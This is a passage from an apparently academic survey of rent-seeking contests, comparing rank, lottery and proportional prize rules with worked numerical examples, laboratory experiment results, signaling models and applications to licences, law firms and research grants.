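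As the task becomes easier, the threshold rises. If somebody is certain to win, the spending can't be justified, however much society values the prize. The ferry service might be worth far more to the islanders than the licence is worth to either firm, but they will get a ferry whether or not the firms lobby. θ therefore has to measure the value of the effort rather than the value of the prize, and it can be zero even when the prize is very valuable.

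More contestants also raise the threshold. In the illustration, a third firm would reduce each firm's spending from 16 to about 12.5, but would raise total spending from 32 to 37 and the threshold from 1.33 to about 1.52. Spillovers, where one firm's research helps its rivals, lower the threshold. Guerra and colleagues find that if spillovers are strong enough, contestants may spend too little even when T is no larger than V.

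Excessive effort in a productive contest is consistent with Lazear and Rosen's result that tournaments are efficient when θ is 1, because the models differ in which output counts and how the prize is set. In the labour tournament, the loser's output is as valuable as the winner's, and competing employers adjust the prize spread until an extra unit of output brings the worker exactly V. In the research contest, only a success counts, and the prize is whatever the discovery earns. That prize is usually too large an incentive because nobody has adjusted it to the value of the effort.

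When a contest is productive rather than purely redistributive, society can also lose if nobody takes part. *Crowding-out in Productive and Redistributive Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2006) studies contests in which people first decide whether to enter and must spend some minimum amount if they do. When effort is very decisive, they enter only some of the time. Suppose two firms may compete for a rent of 100, m is 3 and the minimum is 30. Each enters with probability 80% and spends 60 if it does. Together they spend 96 on average, and 4% of the time neither enters. If the rent is a licence that the government can simply keep, society loses nothing when neither enters, so the average loss is 96. If the rent is a discovery that nobody else will make, society also loses the discovery 4% of the time, which raises the average loss to 100.

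When firms enter only some of the time, their average spending and the average rent left unclaimed always add up to the whole rent. Firms do this only if entering brings no gain on average, so their average spending must equal the rent multiplied by the chance that somebody claims it. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call the rest of the rent the "lost treasure". Discouraging firms from competing therefore reduces waste in the licence contest, but in the discovery contest the lost discoveries offset the saving.

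### Taxing the effort

In principle, a tax of (1 − θ)V on each unit of output would correct both pay schemes. It would reduce the payer's gain from V to θV, and competing employers would then choose the planner's piece rate or prize spread. An income tax can't do this accurately because it doesn't distinguish productive income from rents, and one lawyer may earn both on the same day. Rothschild and Scheuer (2015), in *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, show that the best tax may also be lower than the share of rent-seeking in the economy suggests. In one of their examples, people compete for a fixed pool of rents that makes up 10% of all income, and the best tax rate is only about 5%. A higher tax would discourage some rent-seeking, but each remaining hour of it would then earn more from the pool, which would draw effort away from productive work. If rent-seeking mainly reduced the earnings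 of productive workers, the best tax would be higher than that share suggests. A government would therefore need to know who loses from rent-seeking as well as how much of it there is.

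## Sharing out a fixed rent by rank, by lottery or in proportion to effort

A piece rate costs the payer more when people work harder, so nobody can use one to share out a fixed rent. Suppose a government has import licences worth $100 to divide between two firms, and it offers $2 worth of licences for every dollar a firm spends on lobbying. If each firm spends $25, the government owes them exactly $100 worth, but if each spends $30, it owes them $120 worth. The piece rate for the two department heads in the earlier example kept to the budget only because head office had correctly predicted how hard they would try.

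The closest substitute for a piece rate is a proportional-prize contest, which divides a fixed prize in proportion to effort or performance. India did something similar when it issued import licences according to factory capacity. The rate per unit of effort is the prize divided by total effort, so it falls as others work harder. If both firms double their lobbying, each still receives $50 worth of licences but gets half as much per dollar spent.

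A firm that spends x against a rival that spends y receives

R × x/(x + y)

In a lottery contest, x/(x + y) is a firm's chance of winning the whole rent, so the same expression gives its average winnings. A risk-neutral firm therefore spends the same amount under both rules. When two such firms compete for $100, each spends $25.

At that point, each dollar of lobbying earns $2 on average. Another dollar would add only about $1, because it would lower the rate on the $25 the firm has already spent. This makes the incentive weaker than under a piece rate. If head office divided the department heads' budget of 2 in proportion to effort, each would choose an effort of about 0.71 instead of 1, and together they would waste 25% of the budget instead of 50%. The gap narrows in larger groups, where one person's effort hardly affects the rate. With ten people, proportional division would waste 45%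 of the budget.

### Contestants who dislike risk

A lottery contest pays everything or nothing, while a proportional-prize contest without luck pays each contestant a guaranteed share. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, note that the equilibrium under proportional division does not depend on the contestants' attitudes to risk; in a lottery contest, it does. Suppose two people compete for 100, and either would accept 28 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing. If their risk aversion does not change with income, each will spend 19 in a lottery contest instead of 25. They spend less because a contestant who loses the draw has also lost what he spent, and money matters more to him when he has less of it.

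Risk aversion can increase spending as well as reduce it, because someone who fears losing may spend more to avoid it. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) finds that risk aversion reduces total spending if no contestant is too likely to win and all are prudent, which roughly means that they save more when their future income is less certain.

A contest with lower spending can still be more wasteful, though. Allard (1999), in *Risk Aversion and the Full-Costs of Rent-Seeking*, argues that risk aversion usually makes rent-seeking more wasteful once the cost of bearing risk is included. In the example, each contestant would give up about 22 of an average prize of 50 to avoid the uncertainty. Adding this to their spending raises the total cost of the lottery contest from 38 to about 81, compared with 50 under proportional division. The difference would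 be much smaller for companies whose shareholders also own shares in many other companies.

*Risk-Averse Rent Seeking with Shared Rents* (Long and Vousden, 1987) studied competition for shares of a rent, such as import quota licences, and found that risk and risk aversion keep dissipation below 100% in the long run. *Risky Rents* (Guigou, Lovat and Treich, 2016) explains that this effect could arise because the shares themselves were uncertain in Long and Vousden's model. It studies the case where the shares are certain but the rent's value is not, as with free pollution permits whose future price is unknown. Lobbying for a larger share is then like buying more of a risky asset, and risk-averse contestants do less of it. If the rent in the example were equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, the same two people would spend about 19 each under proportional division too.

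### Three rules in one experiment

*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compares rank, lottery and proportional division in a single model. Two contestants compete for a prize of 100, and an effort of e costs e²/100. Performance is effort multiplied by a random number, drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 when noise is low and from 0 to 2 when it is high. In the rank-based contest, the better performer wins the prize. A contestant's share of total performance is his chance of winning the prize in the lottery, and the fraction of the prize he receives under proportional division.

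The table compares the predictions for risk-neutral players with the laboratory results. The dissipation figures follow from the payoffs, because two contestants' combined payoffs are 100 minus the cost of their effort.

| Rule and noise | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted payoff | Observed payoff | Predicted dissipation | Observed dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 100% | 87% |
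| Rank, high | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 50% | 58% |
| Lottery, low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 | 24% | 61% |
| Lottery, high | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 | 19% | 48% |
| Proportional, low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 24% | 46% |
| Proportional, high | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 | 19% | 42% |

The theory predicts the most effort under rank because ranking adds no luck of its own. A lottery weighted by performance is equivalent to adding a second random shock to each performance and then ranking the results, as the link between Tullock's contest and the tournament implies. The added luck makes near ties less likely, which weakens the incentive to exert effort. Predicted dissipation under the lottery is well below the 50% predicted for the simple lottery contest, mainly because the first units of effort cost little when costs are quadratic.

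The 144 participants were undergraduates at Purdue University. Each played 20 rounds under each of the three rules, so Cason and colleagues could compare the same person's behaviour across rules. Half the sessions had low noise and half had high noise, and the order of the rules varied. In every round, the computer paired the students randomly and anonymously and gave each 100 experimental francs to spend or keep. They chose an effort level between 0 and 100 from a table showing the cost of each level.

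Effort was highest under rank at both noise levels, as predicted. The students also tried significantly harder in the lottery than under proportional division, although the theory predicted no difference between the two. They put in far more effort than predicted under both of these rules. In the rank-based contest, they put in less than predicted when noise was low and about the predicted amount when it was high. The choice of rule therefore mattered about half as much as expected. With low noise, moving from rank to proportional division saved 41% of the prize instead of the predicted 76%.

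In the high-noise rank-order contest, average effort was close to the prediction, but dissipation was 58% instead of 50%. Most of the extra dissipation came from variation in effort. Payoffs were more equal under proportional division. With low noise, their standard deviation was 16.5, compared with 47.1 under rank and 49.7 in the lottery.

### Why people overspend

People in contest experiments usually spend more than the equilibrium amount, perhaps because some of them enjoy winning. Cason and colleagues tested this by having the same students compete for a prize worth nothing, and about 58% made some effort to win it. In the contests for money, the 15 students who tried hardest for the worthless prize made about 9 points more effort than the others. Risk-averse students tended to make less effort under all three rules. Students' preferences about equality had no clear effect.

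Chowdhury and colleagues studied how overspending depends on the rule for awarding the prize and on the cost of effort. Groups of four students at the University of East Anglia competed for a prize of 80, either by lottery or for proportional shares. Each additional unit of effort cost either the same as the last or more. The equilibrium effort was 15 in all four versions. In three of them, the students lost money on average, which means dissipation was above 100%. They made a profit only when they shared the prize proportionally and each additional unit of effort cost more than the last.

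With increasing costs, proportional division reduced average effort by more than 11 points compared with the lottery. With constant costs, the difference was not statistically significant. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest several reasons why proportional division might reduce effort. It produces no clear winner, so people who enjoy winning have less to compete for. It also removes the risk of the draw and lets people see directly how a change in effort affects their earnings. The experiment could not show which of these mattered.

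Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether proportional division reduces spending. *Resource allocation contests* (Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues, 2013) found that people spent less in a single-prize lottery than in a proportional-prize contest or a contest with several prizes. It also found that attitudes to losses helped predict spending in the contests with one or several prizes, where losses were likely, but not under proportional division.

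Sylwestrzak (2025), in *Overbidding in contests*, had pairs of three-person teams compete for 3,000 tokens. In equilibrium, each team would spend 250 tokens, because of the same free-riding as among the farmers competing for a subsidy. Teams spent an average of 1,371 tokens in the lottery and 1,466 under proportional division. The two teams together therefore dissipated 91% and 98% of the prize, compared with a predicted 17%. The difference between the rules came mainly from the first five of the 20 rounds. Sylwestrzak also tried setting a default contribution of one token, which people could change. With the default, average spending was lower under proportional division, at 1,176 tokens, but higher in the lottery.

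An official could not rely on these experiments to choose between a lottery and proportional shares. The evidence that ranking induces more effort than either is stronger, because the 2020 experiment found this effect at both noise levels and the theory predicts it.

### When people can choose whether to compete

The students in these experiments had to take part, and none had an advantage in ability. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, studied what happens when people differ in ability and can stay out. Students added up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. In one contest, the person in a group of four with the most correct answers won $20. In the other, the four shared the $20 in proportion to their correct answers. Instead of competing, students could earn a piece rate of $0.40 per answer.

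In the main experiment, 69 students had three chances to enter each contest. They competed against scores that other students had already recorded, and they could see how well those rivals had done in an earlier piece-rate round. Cason and colleagues arranged for some groups of rivals to be weaker and others stronger, and for some to include a "superstar". These are the proportions who chose to compete:

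| Rivals | Single prize | Proportional prize |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with a superstar | 7% | 51% |
| All choices | 41% | 62% |

If ability decides who comes first, a weaker contestant has almost no chance of winning a single prize but can still earn a share of a proportional one. The proportional contest therefore attracted more people without deterring the strongest. Its contestants solved 1,509 problems, 40% more than the 1,077 solved in the single-prize contest, because more people competed. The average contestant solved slightly fewer problems, 11.7 instead of 12.7, because more of the weaker students took part.

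If the sums had been lobbying and the piece-rate work had been useful, the proportional prize would have drawn 40% more effort into lobbying. Proportional division could therefore waste least when the same people must compete under every rule, but waste more when it attracts additional contestants. The experiment may overstate this effect, because every contestant faced three rivals no matter how many students chose to compete. In a real contest, each new contestant would reduce the others' shares, which would discourage some people from entering.

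Students solved almost the same total number of problems, including those for the piece rate, whether they could enter the proportional contest (2,580) or the single-prize contest (2,517). The rules mainly changed where students put their effort. An organiser trying to attract researchers to a neglected disease would want that change, but an official awarding subsidies probably would not.

### Splitting the rent into smaller prizes

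An organiser can increase effort by concentrating the money in one large prize, judging more precisely or handicapping the strongest contestants, so an official sharing out a rent can often reduce waste by doing the opposite.

Suppose an official splits the 100 in a two-person lottery contest into 70 for the winner and 30 for the loser. The contestants then compete only for the difference of 40, so each spends 10 instead of 25, and dissipation falls from 50% to 20%. In *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests*, Sheremeta finds the same pattern in the laboratory. One grand prize drew more effort than several smaller ones, and unequal prizes drew more than equal ones. Dividing the contestants into separate smaller contests also reduced effort.

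Smaller prizes can reduce waste in very large contests as well. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) considers a contest in which a fraction w of the contestants each win a prize of v, and effort costs A times its square. Dissipation is then

v × f²/(4Aw)

where f is the likelihood that a contestant's luck puts him right on the borderline between winning and losing. Halving every prize halves dissipation, because each contestant makes half as much effort at a quarter of the cost. If luck follows a logistic distribution, dividing a fixed budget equally among half of the contestants instead of a tenth of them reduces dissipation by about 69%.

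These savings depend on keeping the total rent fixed. *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest* (Leppälä, 2021) studies interest groups that want separate favours, such as a tariff for one industry and a subsidy for another. A politician can satisfy several of them but helps only those whose efforts are close enough to the best. Suppose ten groups each want a favour worth 100, and decisiveness m is 1. If only one can succeed, they spend 90 in total and dissipation is 90%. If five succeed on average, dissipation falls to 50%, but the favours are worth 500 in total, so the groups spend 250. Total spending is highest when half of the groups win, so granting more favours can lower the dissipation rate while increasing total waste.

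### Judging less precisely

Less precise judging reduces waste, as in the example of the department heads. In the 2020 experiment by Cason and colleagues, raising noise from low to high reduced dissipation from 87% to 58% when rank decided the winner and from 61% to 48% in the lottery. Under proportional division, dissipation fell only from 46% to 42%. Extra effort always brings a slightly larger share under that rule, so the incentive depends less on whether the contestants are nearly level.

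But an official who judges carelessly may choose worse recipients. Another option is to set a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who meets it. The British Academy does this for some research grants, but the method does not necessarily save effort. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) finds that an organiser who wants the most total effort should use this combination if performance is a fairly accurate measure of effort. The draw gives people who would not have competed for first place a reason to reach the standard. If performance is a less accurate measure, rewarding the best performers produces more effort.

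The height of the standard affects how much of the rent is dissipated. Suppose 100 researchers compete for 20 grants worth 100 each. If meeting the standard costs 20, all of them can meet it and have a one-in-five chance of a grant. They spend 2,000 in total, the full value of the grants. If meeting the standard costs 5, they spend 500 and dissipation is 25%. Valvassori Bolgè also considers an organiser who prefers less effort, for whom the best rule is to ignore performance and give everyone the same chance.

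### Handicaps

When contestants are unequal, the weaker one may give up and the stronger one can relax. A handicap makes both try harder. Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* compares handicaps in lotteries and in all-pay auctions, where the highest spender always wins. The table applies their results to a licence worth 100 to one firm and 25 to another.

| Rule | Total spending | Chance that the higher-value firm wins | Total loss |
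|---|---|---|---|
| Highest spender wins | 15.6 | 87.5% | 25.0 |
| Highest spender wins, lower-value firm's spending counts four times | 62.5 | 50% | 100.0 |
| Lottery contest | 20.0 | 80% | 35.0 |
| Lottery contest, lower-value firm's spending counts four times | 31.3 | 50% | 68.8 |
| Lottery contest, higher-value firm's spending counts four times | 6.9 | 94.1% | 11.3 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 50% | 37.5 |
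| Direct award to the higher-value firm | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Society loses 75 when the licence goes to the firm that values it less, so the total loss includes 75 multiplied by the chance of that happening. This assumes that the licence is worth as much to society as it is to the firm that holds it. The assumption would be wrong if one firm valued the licence more only because it planned to charge customers more.

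When the highest spender wins and there is no handicap, the lower-value firm spends nothing three-quarters of the time. Counting its spending four times puts the firms on equal terms and quadruples total spending. Both firms then expect no net gain, and their combined spending equals the average of their values. Mealem and Nitzan show that this is the most wasteful handicap for an all-pay auction.

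A handicap in the other direction reduces waste. If the higher-value firm's spending is multiplied by four in the lottery contest, the other firm has little reason to compete, and total spending falls from 20 to 6.9. Mealem and Nitzan describe a related model by Epstein and colleagues in which an official who cares enough about the contestants' welfare holds no contest and gives the prize to the one who values it most. But the official has to know which contestant that is. If the firms can influence who gets the advantage, they may compete for that instead.

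Making the result more random can also increase spending when contestants are unequal. In the example, the lottery contest attracts more spending than the all-pay auction because the lower-value firm always has some chance. Mealem and Nitzan report that this happens when one firm values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other. For these two firms, spending peaks at about 20.2 when m is about 1.1, compared with 13.9 when m is 0.5 and 15.6 when the highest spender always wins. An official would therefore have to make the contest considerably more random than the lottery contest to reduce waste below that of the all-pay auction.

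### Equal division and plain lotteries

Equal division and a plain lottery both make effort pointless, because neither lets a contestant change what he can expect to receive. Equal division is better for people who dislike risk. The two risk-averse contestants in the earlier example would each gain 50 from it, while a coin toss for 100 would be worth only 28 to each. A lottery is useful when the prize can't be divided. The University of Amsterdam chose an unweighted lottery to admit medical students for 2026/27, although Valvassori Bolgè reports that the university's stated aims were equal opportunity and diversity rather than saving applicants' effort.

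Neither rule prevents people from spending money to become eligible. Suppose an official divides 100 equally among everyone who applies, and an application costs 1. People will keep applying until there are 100 applicants, whose total spending equals the rent. The same would happen if the official drew one winner at random from the applicants. Making applications cheaper would attract more applicants, so total spending would fall only once everyone who could apply had done so. To avoid this waste, the official needs a list of recipients that nobody can join by spending money.

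Both rules also ignore differences between recipients. If a rent is worth 100 to one firm and 25 to another, equal division yields 62.5 in total, a loss of 37.5. A coin toss loses the same amount on average. If the firms can trade freely afterwards, this loss may disappear, because the firm that values the licence at 25 would sell it to the other for 50. If they cannot trade, the coin toss loses more overall than either contest without a handicap, because the firm that values the licence more highly usually wins a contest. Including the effort spent, the lottery contest loses 35 and the all-pay auction 25.

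## Wasteful effort that helps to pick the right winner

In the example of the two firms that valued a licence differently, the lottery contest lost slightly less value than a coin toss would have, because the firm that valued the licence more lobbied harder and usually won. This tendency to pick the right winner is the best defence of contests with unproductive effort. An official or employer often doesn't know who would make the best use of a prize, and applicants have reason to exaggerate. If effort is easier for better candidates, the amount each candidate does is evidence of quality that worse candidates can't easily fake.

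Economists call this signaling. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, employers can sensibly pay graduates more even if a degree teaches them nothing, provided that less able people find degrees harder to get. The wasted effort then helps employers identify the more able people. Whether this benefit justifies the waste depends on how much effort it takes to tell people apart, and how much better the chosen person is than someone picked at random.

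### Keeping weaker workers out

Lazear and Rosen ran into this problem when they let workers differ in ability. In this version, able workers have a lower marginal cost of effort, and each worker knows his own type but firms do not. If firms ran a separate tournament for each type, with efficient prizes in both, every worker would want to enter the one for able workers.

In the illustration with V = 1 and σ = 0.5, suppose effort costs able workers μ²/2 and less able workers μ². Efficient effort is then 1 for able workers and 0.5 for less able ones. The prize spread is 1.772 in both tournaments, but both prizes are 0.5 higher in the stronger one. A less able worker who stays in the weaker tournament nets 0.25. If he enters the stronger one and cuts his effort to about 0.3, he wins only 16% of the time, but the higher prizes raise his net gain to 0.31.

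Mixing the two types is inefficient. Extra effort matters most against an equal opponent, and the more common type meets its equals more often. Lazear and Rosen find that one type works too hard and the other not hard enough, unless there are equal numbers of both.

Firms can try to keep less able workers out of the stronger tournament by widening its prize spread, since a wide spread is bad for someone who will probably lose. Able workers then work more than is efficient. If σ = 1 in the illustration, the loser's prize is already so low that widening the spread by 2.5% is enough, and the extra effort reduces each able worker's net gain by less than 0.001. If σ = 0.5, the spread has to widen by about 28%, which reduces an able worker's net gain from 0.5 to 0.46. But he could get about 0.475 by entering the weaker tournament and beating the people in it, so the two types would not stay apart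 at these prizes. Lazear and Rosen warn that a separating equilibrium may not exist and, when it does, can be worse than mixing.

A piece rate avoids the problem because each worker stops where his marginal cost equals V, and the firm never needs to know who is able. But a piece rate does not determine who should fill a particular job, such as chief executive. Where that matters, Lazear and Rosen suggest that a series of elimination rounds might be a cheap way to find the best person. They expected firms to rely mostly on credentials and past performance to decide who may compete. If everyone knows who is able, a handicap makes mixed tournaments efficient. Competition between firms would set the handicap at half the gap in effort, or 0.25 in the illustration, so the able worker would still be more likely to win.

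### The rat race in law firms

*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied the same idea to large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants colleagues who like to work hard. They can't observe this directly, so they look at how many hours an associate (a junior lawyer) has billed. Associates respond by working inefficiently long hours. The name "rat race" comes from a 1976 model by George Akerlof, in which people work too fast so that nobody will group them with slower workers.

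Suppose that a partnership among hard workers is worth $300,000 more than a partnership elsewhere (the figures are illustrative). Beyond the efficient schedule, each extra hour costs a hard-working associate $200 more than it produces, and a less keen one $400 more. If the firm requires 750 extra hours before promotion, a less keen associate would lose $300,000 by working them, which cancels the gain and leaves no reason to try. A hard-working associate would lose $150,000, half of what she gains.

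If the net cost of an hour doubled for both associates, the firm would need only 375 extra hours, but the hard worker would still give up $150,000. The waste falls only if the ratio between their costs is larger. If an hour cost the less keen associate $800 and the hard worker still $200, 375 hours would be enough and the hard worker would give up $75,000.

The Boston Fed's *Rat Race* (1997) presents the study by Landers and colleagues as an explanation of why associates compete for "the few lucrative partnership slots". But *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) points out that every associate becomes a partner in the study's model. The long hours sort lawyers into firms with others who have the same taste for work. The model therefore explains long hours but not why many firms dismiss the associates they do not promote.

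Barlevy and Neal explain the long hours differently. In their model, nobody knows at first who would make a good partner, not even the associates. Heavy workloads give the firm more evidence about each associate, and dismissing the unsuccessful ones makes room to try someone new. A planner maximizing the total gain would choose the same long hours.

Barlevy and Neal show that lawyers who leave private practice or the partnership track after about ten years cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rises. This is consistent with the end of an audition, but lawyers who had dropped out of a rat race would presumably cut their hours too. The two accounts differ on what associates know about themselves when they start. If they already know how hard they are willing to work, most of the extra hours only prove it to others.

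### The share of the gain that signaling burns

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate how much of the benefit people lose in proving their ability. They study equilibria in which each level of ability produces a different signal, so observers can work out everyone's ability exactly. The waste ratio is the cost of a person's signal divided by what he would gain if he could prove his ability for free. In their main case, it is the same for everyone:

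β/(β + λ)

Here β is the elasticity of the reward, the percentage by which the reward rises when a person seems 1% more able, and λ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when a person really is 1% more able. (Frankel and Kartik write λ as σ, which already stands for luck here.) Waste is high when small differences in ability bring large differences in reward, and low when able people find signaling much easier than others do.

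In the textbook example, a person whom others believe to have ability A gets a reward of A, and a signal of size a costs him a/A. Both elasticities are then 1, so the waste ratio is 50%. This ratio follows from his incentive to exaggerate. Seeming one unit more able raises his reward by 1, and each extra unit of signal costs him 1/A, so he would exaggerate if it took fewer than A extra units. The required signal must therefore rise at the rate A, which makes it A²/2. Sending it costs him A/2, half of his reward.

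Someone with ability 4, for example, sends a signal of 8 at a cost of 2 and gets a reward of 4, so he gains 2. He could pass for someone with ability 5 by sending a signal of 12.5, but this would cost him 3.125 and leave him with 1.875. Sending the signal of someone with ability 3 would also leave him with 1.875.

If λ were 3 instead of 1, signaling would waste only 25% of the reward. With β at 3 and λ at 1, it would waste 75%. The exact formula requires both elasticities to be constant, but Frankel and Kartik also derive bounds for other cases. If β is 2 and λ is between 1 and 3, signaling wastes between 40% and 67% of each person's reward.

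As in the law-firm example, the waste ratio does not depend on how difficult the signal is. If preparing for an exam becomes twice as burdensome at every level, students prepare less, and the total burden on each stays the same. Frankel and Kartik apply this to the debate over the SAT, an American college entrance test that has recently become shorter and simpler to reduce stress. In their model, a test that gave able students a larger advantage would reduce waste, but one that was only easier or harder would not. They note that this might not hold if some students were simply good at taking tests.

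Smaller rewards do not change the ratio either, but they reduce the amount wasted on signaling proportionally, so halving the reward halves the waste.

### Signaling in a tournament

In a tournament, competition determines how steeply the reward rises with ability. Frankel and Kartik let contestants send signals and give the prize to whoever seems most able. With more contestants, a small increase in ability raises the chance of winning by a larger proportion, so β and waste both rise. Adding prizes lowers both.

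If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ is 1, then β is n − 1 and the waste ratio is (n − 1)/n. A lottery contest has the same dissipation but, unlike the contest here, does not always give the prize to the best contestant.

If each unit of effort costs more than the last, dissipation in a Tullock contest can stay well below 100% however many people compete. With quadratic costs and winning chances equal to shares of effort, it never exceeds 50%. By contrast, signaling eventually consumes the full value of the prizes as the number of contestants grows, however costs rise with effort, because each contestant has to separate himself from rivals who are almost as able.

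Under the same assumptions, three contestants competing for a prize of 100 waste 67% of it. If the official adds a second prize of 100, they waste only about 42% of the combined 200, but the amount wasted rises from 67 to 83.

Whether the contest is better than drawing lots depends on how much society gains from an abler winner. Suppose that, besides the prize of 100, society gains an amount B times the winner's ability. With ten contestants, the best has an average ability of about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. The contest therefore adds 0.41B to society's gain but wastes 90, so it is better than drawing lots only if B is more than 220. The threshold is 300 with two contestants and approaches 200 as the number grows. Here, the difference between the best and worst possible winner must be worth at least twice as much to society as the prize is to the contestants. For the ferry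 licence, B is zero if both firms would run the service equally well.

### When it is better not to find out

Frankel and Kartik also consider a labour market in which information about ability is useful. Firms invest in the workers they hire, and the investment produces more when the worker is more able. When workers signal, firms know how much to invest in each. In a pooling equilibrium, nobody signals and firms treat everybody as average. This wastes no effort, but firms invest too little in the best workers and too much in the worst.

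Signaling does better than pooling if

λ/(β + λ) > (average ability)^β / (average of ability^β)

The left side is the share of the full-information gain that remains after signaling costs, and the right side is the share that firms capture by pooling, which means treating everyone as average. Suppose β and λ are both 2, so signaling keeps 50%. If abilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, pooling keeps 75% and is better. But pooling may keep much less if a few people are far more able than the rest. For example, it keeps only 37% if the logarithm of ability follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

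Something similar is true when applicants know how much they value a prize and can show it only by wasting resources, which economists call money burning. Suppose a licence is worth between 0 and 100 to each of two firms, with every value equally likely, and neither firm knows the other's value. If the licence goes to the highest spender, the winner values it at 66.7 on average, but the two firms spend a total of 33.3, leaving a net gain of 33.3. A coin toss would leave an average net gain of 50 because the firms would spend nothing, so the contest does worse even though the licence always goes to the firm that values it more.

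The contest does better if high values are rare but very large, because a high-value firm then usually faces a rival with too little at stake to force it to spend much. Suppose the licence is worth 10 to a firm with probability 90% and 410 with probability 10%. The average value is again 50, so a coin toss leaves 50, but a contest leaves 72 after the firms' spending.

Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden's *Optimal mechanism design and money burning* (2008) and Daniele Condorelli's *What money can't buy* (2012) give general conditions for using a contest. If very high values become rare at least as quickly as in an exponential distribution, random allocation is best. If they become rare more slowly, the official should give the prize to whoever values it most, despite the waste. For some distributions, it is best to rank applicants over part of the range of values and draw lots over the rest.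 The two papers model the waste differently. According to Li and Qiu's *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026), Hartline and Roughgarden make an applicant's payoff fall in proportion to what he burns, while Condorelli lets the designer choose what the signals cost.

### Ranking some applicants and drawing lots among others

In Spence's model, people must make an effort for anyone to see their ability, whereas in Li and Qiu's, an honest application already shows it, but applicants can spend resources to exaggerate. For example, a company bidding for a contract can set up shell companies to look bigger than it is, and a researcher can inflate the promise of a project. The official wants to choose deserving applicants but also cares about the applicants' welfare, which falls when they exaggerate.

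Ranking can work without waste. *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling*, a companion paper by Li and Qiu, gives an example with two applicants whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The prize is worth 1, and adding 0.1 to one's score costs 0.1. If the higher score wins, adding 0.1 raises an applicant's chance of winning by at most ten percentage points, which is worth no more than it costs. Both can therefore submit honest scores.

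Asking only the likely winner to prove his claim through wasteful effort would not reduce the waste, which would average 0.67 in the same example. An applicant who learns that he is the likely winner is almost sure to gain from exaggerating, so the official has to demand enough proof to deter a weaker applicant from lying to get into that position.

Applicants stop being honest when a slightly higher score improves their chance of winning enough to justify the effort. Another of Li and Qiu's examples also has two applicants, but high abilities are more common. If everyone is honest, an applicant of ability A wins with probability A². Raising a score by 0.01 takes effort equivalent to one percentage point of that probability. Going from 0.30 to 0.31 adds only 0.6 points, so it isn't worth doing, but going from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 1.6 points, so it is.

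The best rule divides the range of abilities into up to three kinds of interval:

- In a "no-tension" interval, the official ranks applicants strictly, and nobody exaggerates because it would cost more than it gained.
- In a "no-effort" interval, strict ranking would make people exaggerate, so the official partly randomizes. A higher score still improves an applicant's odds, but only slowly enough that exaggerating is not worthwhile.
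- In an "efficient" interval, the official ranks strictly and accepts that people will exaggerate.

Li and Qiu prove that it is never best to randomize just enough to reduce but not eliminate exaggeration within an interval. The table illustrates several rules using their example. In a weighted draw, the abler applicant has better odds but may lose.

| Rule | Average ability of the winner | Total cost of exaggeration |
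|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 0.800 | 0.146 |
| Weighted draw if both abilities are between 0.40 and 0.69, otherwise ranking | 0.7996 | 0.130 |
| Weighted draw if both abilities are above about 0.22, otherwise ranking | 0.775 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.667 | 0 |

The first weighted draw cuts waste by about 11% and hardly affects the quality of the winner, because when it picks the wrong applicant, the right one was only slightly better. The first draw also saves effort among people above the interval, since they no longer need to outdo exaggerated scores from those just below them. The second draw eliminates the waste and still chooses a much better winner on average than a coin toss does. Strict ranking would be better than the second draw only if a full point of ability were worth nearly six times as much as the prize.

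If there is one prize and a very large number of applicants, strict ranking without exaggeration works for almost the whole range of abilities. Li and Qiu prove that this does not make a simple winner-take-all contest nearly ideal. A few applicants near the top, the likely winners, still put a lot of effort into beating each other. Drawing lots among them raises the official's payoff by a proportion that does not shrink to zero as the number of applicants grows.

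When a sizeable share of applicants win prizes, as in college admissions, the draw should instead cover those near the cutoff. They have the most to gain from a slightly higher score, and it matters least which of them gets in.

*Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (Yan, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where contestants face a simpler choice of whether or not to make a costly effort. A designer who cares enough about the cost of effort should always add some randomness, for example by sometimes deliberately misrecording performance. But in this model it is almost impossible to reduce the cost without also choosing less able winners. Yan also cites evidence that students admitted by lottery tend to perform worse than those admitted through a contest.

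### Research grants

Grant competitions are a good test of this argument, because a funder wants good research and has little use for the proposals themselves. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey of top American universities in which academics spent 8% of their working time on grant proposals, equal to 19% of the time they had for research.

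In Gross and Bergstrom's model, researchers have projects of different scientific value, and strong proposals are easier to write for better projects. Writing a proposal also has some scientific value because it can sharpen ideas. In their main example, this benefit makes up for a third of the effort of writing, and the rest is waste. The funder aims to maximize the value of the research it funds minus the value of the research that people give up to write proposals.

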